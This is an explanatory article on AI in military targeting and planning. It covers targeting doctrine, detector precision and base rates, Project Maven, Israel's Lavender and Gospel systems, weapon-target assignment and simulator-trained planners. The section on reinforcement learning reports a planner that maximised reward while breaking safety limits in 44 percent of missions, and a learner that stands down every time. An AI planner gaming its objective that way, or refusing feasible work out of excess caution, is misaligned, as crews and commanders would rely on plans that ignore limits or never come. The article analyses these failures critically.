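# Large language models and other AI in military command and targeting

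## How armed forces choose targets and plan operations

Targeting is the process of deciding what to attack and by what means. Planning is the broader process in which a commander and staff work out how to carry out a mission. Both require large amounts of information, and over the past decade armed forces have given parts of that work to artificial intelligence. Software now labels vehicles in drone video, scores people and places by how closely they resemble known targets, matches weapons to targets, summarises reports and, in some drones, steers the weapon. The main current example is Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform in which US forces view intelligence, select targets and assign weapons. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets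 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

Military staffs use these tools within procedures that existed before them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force might act against. It can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. Its importance depends on what it could contribute to the commander's objectives. If a program recognises a radar in a photograph, somebody still has to work out whether destroying that radar would serve those objectives.

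### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that a staff knows about early enough to plan for. It starts from the commander's objectives. Analysts study an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. Other specialists work out which weapon or non-lethal means would have the intended effect. The commander approves a prioritised list, units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the damage before the next round. The staff also keeps a no-strike list of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

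Targeting and planning for air operations follow a timetable, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff put at a notional 72 hours. Because each day needs its own order, a headquarters usually works on at least five orders at once. Staff are still setting objectives for the newest while analysts assess the results of the oldest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI offers a chance to revisit this decades-old timeline.

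Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the current plan left out. A known target may become reachable sooner than expected, or a missile launcher may turn up unexpectedly on a road. Staff handle such cases within the current day's operations, sometimes in minutes. Targeting is deliberate when there is time to add the target to an order and dynamic when there is not. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to distinguish the two by whether the target is fixed or moving. For example, a staff can plan an attack on a mobile launcher days ahead, keep aircraft on call, and strike when the launcher appears.

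Dynamic targeting has six steps, and most of the AI in later sections works on one or more of them:

1. **Find.** A sensor picks up something that might be a target. Staff decide whether it needs action now, can wait for deliberate targeting or needs more watching. If it is no target at all, they drop it or enter it on the no-strike list.
2. **Fix.** Analysts point more sensors at the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed.
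3. **Track.** Sensors keep the object in view. If they lose it, the staff usually has to go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
4. **Target.** Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and get a decision.
5. **Engage.** The order goes to a unit, which has to receive it and understand it before it strikes.
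6. **Assess.** Analysts make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mostly on intelligence and surveillance, while targeting and engaging require labour, forces and decisions. Image recognition helps mainly with the surveillance work and much less with targeting, the fourth step, where staff have to satisfy many separate requirements. The pressure to shorten that step began before AI. The 2018 doctrine already allowed for an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons to carry out the whole sequence, with much less coordination and a shorter approval.

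### The checks before a strike

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) identify three safeguards in the publication: positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and legal review before a commander approves. They add that these safeguards work only if analysts have time to do them seriously.

Positive identification means reasonable certainty that a target is a lawful military one. Staff establish this in the fix step by looking at the target, analysing its electronic emissions, or using "friend or foe" systems, which exchange coded signals with friendly aircraft. They must keep checking up to and during the attack, and the force must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

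To produce a collateral damage estimate, trained and certified staff assess how much harm a given weapon would probably do to nearby civilians and civilian property. *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, sets out the method and also covers the no-strike list. The method produces casualty estimates, but under the doctrine the decision to strike does not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The legal principle of proportionality requires the commander to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, even though the two have no common unit. If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

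Legal review under the publication means that a military lawyer must be immediately available and should be consulted at every level of command, during both planning and execution. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, and the passage on lawyers does not require a signature for each strike. The publication is doctrine, so a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, but the law of war behind it is binding.

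All three checks rely on the same intelligence. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a paper on international humanitarian law (the law of war), warns that commanders and lawyers who do not understand the weaknesses and common biases of intelligence analysis may give too much weight to vague or wrong assessments. If the database lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, the identification, the damage estimate and the legal advice can all be wrong. Dynamic targeting adds to the risk because, although the same general standards apply, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may not get to know a target in the same detail before the attack.

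### From a commander's intent to a plan

Target lists support a plan, which the staff produces through a separate procedure. The commander states an intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, and the staff turns that into orders. The U.S. Army's handbook on its version of the procedure, *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as the way staffs put the commander's vision into operation. *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, from the commercial publisher The Lightning Press, lists seven steps in the version for joint operations, which involve more than one service: initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the writing of the plan or order.

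A course of action is one candidate plan for the mission. If the mission is to reopen a port, the courses might be an assault from the sea, an advance overland, and a blockade that forces the garrison out. Planners first test whether each course is valid. The Sri Lanka Navy, whose planning doctrine follows the same general scheme, lists five tests. A course must be suitable (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the force has the means and the time), acceptable (the result would justify the likely losses), distinguishable (it really differs from the others) and complete. The staff then wargames each course that passes against selected enemy courses of action, playing through move and countermove to find weaknesses, risks and shortages. After the wargaming, the staff compares the courses and presents them to the commander, who chooses one.

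Military history gives reasons to be careful when using scores to compare plans. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and it was a poor indication of the enemy's will to keep fighting. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it was an effective measure. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, also cites work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. Morale, surprise and leadership are harder to measure, and a program can rank plans only on what someone has been able to express as data.

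### Five kinds of AI

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already telling commanders to automate the targeting cycle where possible. They called this automation "decision support technology" and warned against relying on it for expertise. They mostly meant databases and weapon-effects calculators. Today's tools fall into five broad kinds, and one platform may combine several.

**Computer vision** software locates objects in images or video and gives each one a label, such as "truck" or "launcher", usually with a confidence score. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System shows detections inside yellow boxes on the user's screen, and a person can confirm or correct the label.

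**Scoring models** use records about a person, place or object, such as movements or communications, to score how closely it resembles known targets. Someone must then choose the score above which a case counts as suspicious. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting.

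**Planning algorithms** take a goal, a list of available forces and a set of constraints, and produce one or more plans, often ranked. A plan can be as small as the choice of an aircraft for one strike. An algorithm in Maven Smart System, for example, proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

**Language models**, which are trained on large amounts of text, answer questions, summarize documents and draft plans by predicting the next piece of text. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Gallitelli examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action. The characteristic fault of language models is hallucination, a fluent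 statement that is false or has no basis in the sources.

Once activated, **autonomous weapons** select and attack targets without further human action. They use data from their own sensors, together with a description of the target and limits that people set beforehand. Many rely on computer vision, so the same recognition software can run on an analyst's computer or on a drone.

Any system that labels or scores things will sometimes flag a harmless person or object as a target, which is a false positive, and sometimes miss a real target. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the system flags. For example, an area might contain 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers. If a system flags 60 vehicles and 40 of those are launchers, its precision is 40/60, or 67 percent, and its recall is 40/50, or 80 percent. It has produced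 20 false positives and missed 10 launchers. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 vehicles that the system sorts correctly, is 97 percent, but this figure is misleading because a system that flagged nothing would score 95 percent. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall and reduces precision.

### One launcher, two systems

How much a false positive matters depends on whether a person decides to attack after the system labels a target. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends actions, but a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks it without a person making a decision in between.

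In a decision-support system, a vision model detects a vehicle in drone video, draws a box around it and labels it. An analyst compares the detection with radar images or intercepted signals and accepts the label. A language model summarizes the week's reports about the road the vehicle is on, and a planning algorithm lists the aircraft within reach. Staff estimate the danger to people in a nearby farmhouse, a lawyer advises, and the commander approves a strike on that vehicle. An operator sends the order and watches the result on the same screen. This system keeps a human *in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve each action.

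With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a type of target, a search area and a time limit before launch. The staff has to estimate the damage for the whole area, because nobody yet knows where the launcher will be, and the farmhouse is one of many buildings the weapon might end up near. The weapon flies out, searches, and attacks when its software finds a close enough match. If an operator is watching and can call off the attack, but does not have to approve it, the human is *on the loop*. If the weapon has no radio link, or the enemy jams it, the human is *out of the loop* and cannot intervene after launch. Suppose the vehicle is really a fuel truck. An analyst using the decision-support system had a chance to reject the wrong label, but the autonomous weapon will attack the truck unless an operator notices the mistake in time.

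US commanders describe their use of AI as decision support. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 during the Iran campaign, as quoted by CSET. His statement does not specify how much checking comes before those decisions. People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias, and a person who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally in the loop. Human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision, according to Kane and Chaudhry's account of the +972 investigation of Lavender.

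## Image recognition and scoring models

Detectors are the computer vision programs that produce the yellow boxes on a Maven Smart System screen. Scoring models apply similar methods to records about people and buildings, and their results are much harder to check. An analyst can check the label "tank" by looking at the picture again, but a picture rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group.

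### Training a detector

Developers begin with labelled footage. An annotator draws a box around each object of interest and assigns it a class, such as "truck" or "tank", from a list. The training set also needs negative examples, which are scenes and objects that could be mistaken for a target. In US intelligence work, these often matter as much as the positive ones, according to Pierson (2026) in *Sensing the Threat*. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces US intelligence from imagery. A detector trained on many missile launchers but few long civilian trucks will probably confuse the two.

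The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the pixels of a frame and outputs candidate boxes, each with a score for every class. During training, a program compares these boxes with the annotator's and computes an error, which is larger when a box is in the wrong place or has the wrong label. The program then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Developers usually judge the position of a box by its overlap with the annotator's box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 pixels share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43 percent, which counts as a miss under a common rule that requires 50 percent. After training, developers test the network on labelled footage that they held back.

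Good labels are hard to get. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery. The project then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

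When the detector is in use, the software discards every box whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold and shows the rest. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the boxes with that score are correct. Developers can check calibration on test footage, but the result holds only for similar images.

### A hundred launchers among ten thousand vehicles

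Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector catches 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. That gives 90 true alarms and 198 false ones (2 percent of 9,900), so only 31 percent of the 288 alarms are correct. Most alarms are false despite the seemingly low error rates because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to one, and 2 percent of them is more than 90 percent of the launchers.

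The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of launchers among all vehicles, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of harmless vehicles that the detector wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The share of vehicles that are launchers, *p*, depends on the place and not on the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would give 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so 83 percent of its alarms would be right. With only 10 launchers, it would give 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only 4 percent would be right. Precision on a test range full of launchers is therefore a poor guide to precision on a busy motorway.

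Moving the threshold changes *r* and *f* together. The middle row below shows the detector just described. The other two rows show made-up but plausible values for the same detector at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False positives | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 792 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
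| High | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A staff that urgently needs to find launchers and has enough analysts to check 889 alarms might choose the low threshold. If a weapon attacks without a further check, even the high threshold would result in 20 attacks on harmless vehicles.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose analysts point a different sensor at all 288 flagged vehicles, and this check confirms 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the others. That leaves 81 launchers and about 10 harmless vehicles, so 89 percent of the remaining alarms are right. The gain is smaller if the analyst only looks again at the same blurred frame, because whatever misled the detector may mislead the analyst too. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, similarly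 told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of data.

### The first years of Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017. US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had won Work's support with a modest demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, a startup trained a model for $120,000 on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

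By the end of 2017 the Maven team had algorithms running in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately and might find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the markings flickered. It also picked up everything. Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how they used the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a filled blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began using the software again, and during a live raid it marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of them had seen.

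Kraus reports that the detections were still wrong more than half the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure for an algorithm that the team sent to the Middle East that December. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. The two figures come from different places and may not measure the same thing. If more than half of all detections are wrong, precision is below 50 percent, but a detector with low precision can still find most of the real objects, as the launcher example showed.

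Google supplied some of Maven's early algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that commitment less than seven years later. The contract ran into 2019, with Google's software supporting operations in Afghanistan. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained the software for Maven until Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and ended the work. Cukor had also wanted Google to build the map display. He took that idea to Palantir, whose prototype became Maven Smart System.

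Some of the people behind Maven believed that better detection would save civilians. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, killed ten civilians. A Maven team member later wrote that they would have lived without the delays in applying AI to drone video. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced harm there. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia both rose afterwards. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that changes in US policy contributed to the rise, so it is unclear from the figures how much of it, if any, was due to the software.

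### Snow, new sensors and new regions

A neural network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training images, which can include the background. On desert sand, a tank is a dark shape with a hard shadow. Snow covers its edges and changes the contrast, while camouflage breaks up its outline. The tank's shape also looks different from directly overhead than from an angle, and an infrared camera records heat instead of colour. A new region brings new terrain and vehicle types. In all these cases, the object may be obvious to a person, but the network may not recognise it because the pixels no longer resemble the training examples.

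Maven's detectors repeatedly lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. According to Manson, detectors that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, and the algorithms failed to recognise objects in the snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. At sea, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking if a boat has only one camera.

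A drop in accuracy is more dangerous if the confidence scores stay high, because an operator who sees only the scores gets no warning. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a case in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers had given an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When they switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Raising the confidence threshold would not have solved this, because the wrong answers had high scores too.

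The remedy is to collect new images and retrain the models. In Ukraine, the US team gathered satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms, and the scores began to recover. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it sent 267. But the retraining took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Retraining also requires pictures of the enemy's equipment, which are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers can fill some of the gap with synthetic images, which they generate from real ones.

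Pierson adds that the government's secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need, and that its approval procedures freeze a model while the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. Knowing that an object is a tank is often enough for general analysis, but whether it is a T-72 or a T-90 may matter for targeting, and those finer labels go out of date sooner.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This fits the other evidence that detectors do best on objects in the open, in places their developers have already photographed.

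### Maven against human analysts

The clearest public comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the corps's evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. These figures, which date from 2024, measure whether the software or analyst named an object correctly, but not whether the object was a lawful target. Kane and Chaudhry give no separate counts of missed objects and false positives, so readers cannot calculate Maven's precision.

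In the project's early years the Maven team had no human baseline, so it was hard to say whether an algorithm was better or worse than a person. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software can search far more ground. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a region, and analysts have time to look at 1 percent of the imagery. If they correctly identify 84 percent of the tanks in it, they would find about 8. A detector that searches all the imagery and identifies 60 percent would find 600, along with an unknown number of false positives for someone to check. This wider coverage is a good reason to use a detector to decide where analysts should look, but it does not justify accepting the detector's labels unchecked, since by the corps's figures Maven named 40 percent of objects wrongly, compared with 16 percent for analysts.

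No later figure is public. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. The NGA's later releases cover other subjects. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay in running images through the models, had improved by 80 percent in a year. MeriTalk reported that the agency had set up a scheme to judge the accuracy, reliability and security of such models and had accredited two, one of them from Maven.

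Specialists disagree about how good the technology is. Pierson calls it mature and blames slow adoption on institutions, where analysts treat the output as advisory even when models do better than people working alone. Pierson's main evidence is the wide use of computer vision in commerce, medicine and the war in Ukraine. Manson has heard that the newer detectors for Chinese ships have many problems and are still less accurate than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. The two may be talking about different tasks. Pierson's best examples are detecting changes at a site and monitoring known objects, where a false alarm does little harm because an analyst can discard it. The public evidence on choosing targets is still a 2024 test that Maven lost.

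### Lavender and the Gospel

Image recognition software can correctly detect a vehicle without identifying who is inside, and a strike based on that detection can hit the wrong people. During the 2019 US raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle and a ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying a farm worker and two friends, according to Bureau of AI's summary of the Airwars investigation. The friends died and the worker lost an arm, though the US military rejected his claim.

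Most of what the public knows about Israel's Lavender system comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The model found features these people shared and searched for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features that such a machine could use, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address.

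Lavender gave each person a rating from 1 to 100, and a high rating made someone a potential target, as International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* explains. Abraham's sources said the number of targets depended on the rating threshold, which they lowered on days when they were short of targets. The number peaked at about 37,000 people.

The 10 percent error rate comes from a check early in the war, when officers reviewed by hand a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They concluded that about 90 percent belonged to one of the groups. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. A lower threshold would normally raise the error rate as well. The 3,700 figure is not a count of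 deaths, since some of these people may never have been attacked, and it leaves out family members and neighbours who died in strikes on others.

The base rate matters here as it did for launchers. If Lavender rated all 2.3 million residents, the 3,700 people wrongly flagged would be about 0.16 percent of those who were not militants. At the launcher detector's false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the system would have wrongly flagged some 45,000 people.

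Abraham's sources said the 20-second reviews were mainly to make sure that the target was a man. Reviewing 37,000 people this way would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The check would reveal when the system had flagged a woman by mistake, but not when it had wrongly rated a man as a militant, which probably accounted for most of the errors.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that the output is advisory and people make the decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Abraham's sources agree that a person approved each strike, so the main dispute is over how much that person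 checked. Records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a name would do much to settle this, but neither side has published any. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), concludes that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out buildings and other structures as targets. An earlier +972 investigation, summarised by The Conversation, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". According to Common Dreams, it could produce dozens in a single day. Buildings are harder to check than tanks but easier than people. A drone can confirm where a house is, but not whether a militant uses its basement as a command post, and that use can change from one week to the next.

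### Why a person's score is hard to verify

To measure a model's accuracy, testers need ground truth, meaning correct answers established without the model's help. They can usually get it for tanks. Several people can label the same photograph independently, testers can check the labels against data from a second sensor, and someone may be able to inspect the wreck after the battle.

Membership of an armed group is harder to establish, because members hide it and people disagree about what counts. Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed police and civil defence workers as well as fighters. Fortune's (2024) account of the investigation noted that Lavender's developers included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on such examples will tend to flag more civil defence workers. If testers use the same loose definition, they will count those flags as correct. The 90 percent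 figure therefore measures how often intelligence officers agreed with Lavender, and both may have been wrong about some people.

Reliable negative examples are scarce too. Developers can easily collect thousands of pictures of vehicles that are not tanks, but they can rarely be certain that a man has no secret role in a militia. The features are also indirect. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, relatives of militants and people who had acquired a militant's old phone, because their communications resembled those of militants. Even when the rating fits the phone's records, someone has to establish who is carrying the phone now.

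Mistakes about people are also less likely to be discovered afterwards than mistakes about equipment. If a missile hits a fuel truck that the software labelled a launcher, a drone can photograph the wreck and the developers can correct the label. But a man's body does not show whether he was a militant. Unless someone investigates, he may stay in the records as one, and developers may train the next version of the model on that record.

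A reviewer can still look for direct evidence of what a person does, such as an intercepted order or footage of him firing a rocket, but that takes far longer than 20 seconds. According to Abraham, officers in the early weeks of the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a rating.

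## Planning algorithms and courses of action

Once a staff has accepted a target, it must decide what to send against it, by which route and when. Software can propose an answer in three ways. An optimiser searches the possible plans for the one that scores best under a formula. With reinforcement learning, a program flies a mission thousands of times in a simulator and shifts towards the choices that scored well. A language model writes the plan as text. The methods need different inputs and differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about the plans they produce. With any of them, a plan can fail because nobody supplied a fact that an experienced officer would have thought of, such as cloud over the target.

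### Assigning weapons to targets

The textbook case for an optimiser is the weapon-target assignment problem. A force has several weapons and several targets, and each weapon can go to only one target. The staff gives every target *j* a value Vⱼ, and estimates the probability pᵢⱼ that weapon *i* would destroy it. The optimiser then looks for the assignment that leaves the least expected value standing:

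minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product over the weapons assigned to target *j* is the probability that the target survives all of them. A target that no weapon attacks keeps its full value.

Suppose the targets are a radar worth 10 and a fuel depot worth 6. Weapon A destroys the radar with probability 0.8 and the depot with probability 0.5. Weapon B destroys the radar with probability 0.7 and the depot with probability 0.2. If A is assigned to the depot and B to the radar, the radar survives with probability 0.3 and the depot with probability 0.5, so the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.0. In clear weather, the other three possible plans all leave more expected value.

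| Plan | Value left, clear sky | Value left, cloud blinds A at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| A on the depot, B on the radar | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Both on the radar | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| A on the radar, B on the depot | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Both on the depot | 12.4 | 14.8 |

A planner in a hurry might start with the best single match, weapon A against the radar, which removes 8 of the 16 points. Weapon B then removes slightly more as a second shot at the radar (1.4 points) than it would against the depot (1.2 points), so both weapons go to the radar and 6.6 points remain. A was the only weapon with a decent chance against the depot, and this shortcut uses it on the radar.

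A person can check four plans by hand, but 20 weapons and 10 targets allow 10²⁰ plans, and no known method solves every large case quickly. As it searches, an optimiser tracks the score of the best plan so far and a bound that no plan can beat. When the two are equal, that plan is provably optimal. If time runs out first, the gap between them is the most by which any other plan could beat it. The shortcut of picking the best remaining match each time always removes at least half as much expected value as the best plan would, and here it removed 9.4 points out of a possible 10.0.

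These proofs apply only to the formula, whose accuracy depends on the numbers entered. Suppose weapon A finds its target with an infrared camera, and cloud has cut its chance against the depot from 0.5 to zero. If nobody updates that number, the optimiser returns the same plan as before, with the same proof of optimality and the same predicted score of 6.0, but the plan actually leaves 9.0. With the right number, the optimiser would have sent both weapons to the radar, leaving 6.6.

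Smaller mistakes can also change the best plan. It changes if A's chance against the depot drops below 0.4, or if the commander values the depot at 4 instead of 6, and nobody can measure that value as they can a weapon's reliability. The formula also assumes that weapons fail independently. It gives the radar a 6 percent chance of surviving two shots, but if both weapons fly to the same wrong coordinates, both will miss. The sum also has no term for civilians. A staff can forbid any pairing that fails the collateral damage estimate, or it can subtract a penalty for expected casualties. Setting that penalty means putting a number on a comparison that doctrine leaves to the commander's judgement.

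### Learning to plan in a simulator

A whole air strike is harder to express as a formula, because whether the bombers get through depends on how well an earlier attack on the air defences went, and that depends on timing, routes and luck. A simulator can model all of this. For reinforcement learning, developers define the choices open to the planner and a reward, which is a score for each finished mission. The program that makes the choices, known as the policy, starts by choosing more or less at random. After each batch of missions, an update rule raises the probability of the choices that earned more than expected.

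Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, studied air strike planning in the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations. Each plan has six parts: when to attack the air defences relative to the main strike, which corridor the strike aircraft use, which corridor the aircraft attacking the defences use, whether to release weapons close in or from a distance, whether to send decoys ahead, and how much of the defence must be gone before the strike aircraft continue. These choices give 8,640 combinations, some of which amount to standing down. The reward depends mostly on the target value destroyed and the number of crewed aircraft that survive. There are also three limits: at least 90 percent of the crewed aircraft must survive, every survivor must return with at least 15 percent of its fuel, and none may enter closed airspace.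 Each scenario has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the survival limit.

The researchers gave each of seven learning methods 8,000 training missions, then tested the resulting policies on 200 fresh versions of each of five scenarios. The method that maximised only the reward earned the most reward but broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. Survival counts towards the reward, but the fuel reserve and the closed airspace appear only in the limits, which this method ignored. So it had almost no information about two of the three things it was supposed to avoid, like the optimiser that had no entry for cloud.

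Developers who add limits to a planner must also decide whether the permitted rate of violations applies on average or in each situation. In an example from Bagci and colleagues, a planner meets an easy situation and a hard one equally often and may break a limit in 5 percent of missions. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and breaks a limit 10 percent of the time in the hard situation but never in the easy one. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If the 5 percent is an average, the planner can use the cautious plan everywhere, and all the violations fall on the crews who fly in the hard situation. If the 5 percent applies to each situation, the planner must stand down in the hard one, which lowers the average reward from 0.80 to 0.55.

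The same problem appeared in the tests, where a method that controls only the average could keep its average violation rate within 5 percent and still break limits at almost four times that rate in a single scenario. The researchers' method, HardNet-PPO, restricts the policy to plans that have passed a learned risk model. Only HardNet-PPO kept its estimated violation rate within 5 percent in every scenario, and it earned about as much reward as the best of the other methods with limits.

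A planner of this kind therefore has a tested error rate, which is weaker than a proof but still useful. For 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below 5 percent, a policy must break a limit in no more than 4 of 200 test missions. The result holds only for missions like the simulated ones, so the error rate is unknown if the enemy's missiles reach further than those in the simulator.

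Reinforcement learning can also produce an overly cautious planner. Showing with the same confidence that a plan's violation rate is within 5 percent takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and a learner that gets a penalty whenever it approaches a risky plan may never complete that many. It then stands down every time and has a perfect safety record. Bagci and colleagues point out that this record looks the same whether the learner missed a good plan or no good plan existed.

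### Plans written by a language model

Optimisers and simulators need numbers, but commanders express their intent in prose. Staff can give a language model the order, a list of forces and a description of the ground, ask for three courses of action, and then object to one of them in plain English, all without writing a formula or a reward. However, they cannot prove anything about a plan from the way the model produced it. The model predicts text that fits the request, so a well-written plan may include a tanker aircraft that does not exist or a route beyond the bomber's range.

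Other software can catch some of these mistakes afterwards. A program can compare the route with a table of ranges, and a simulator can run the plan. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a plan would accomplish the mission, or whether the three courses differ in more than wording. Planners have to make those checks themselves, as they do with a plan from a junior officer.

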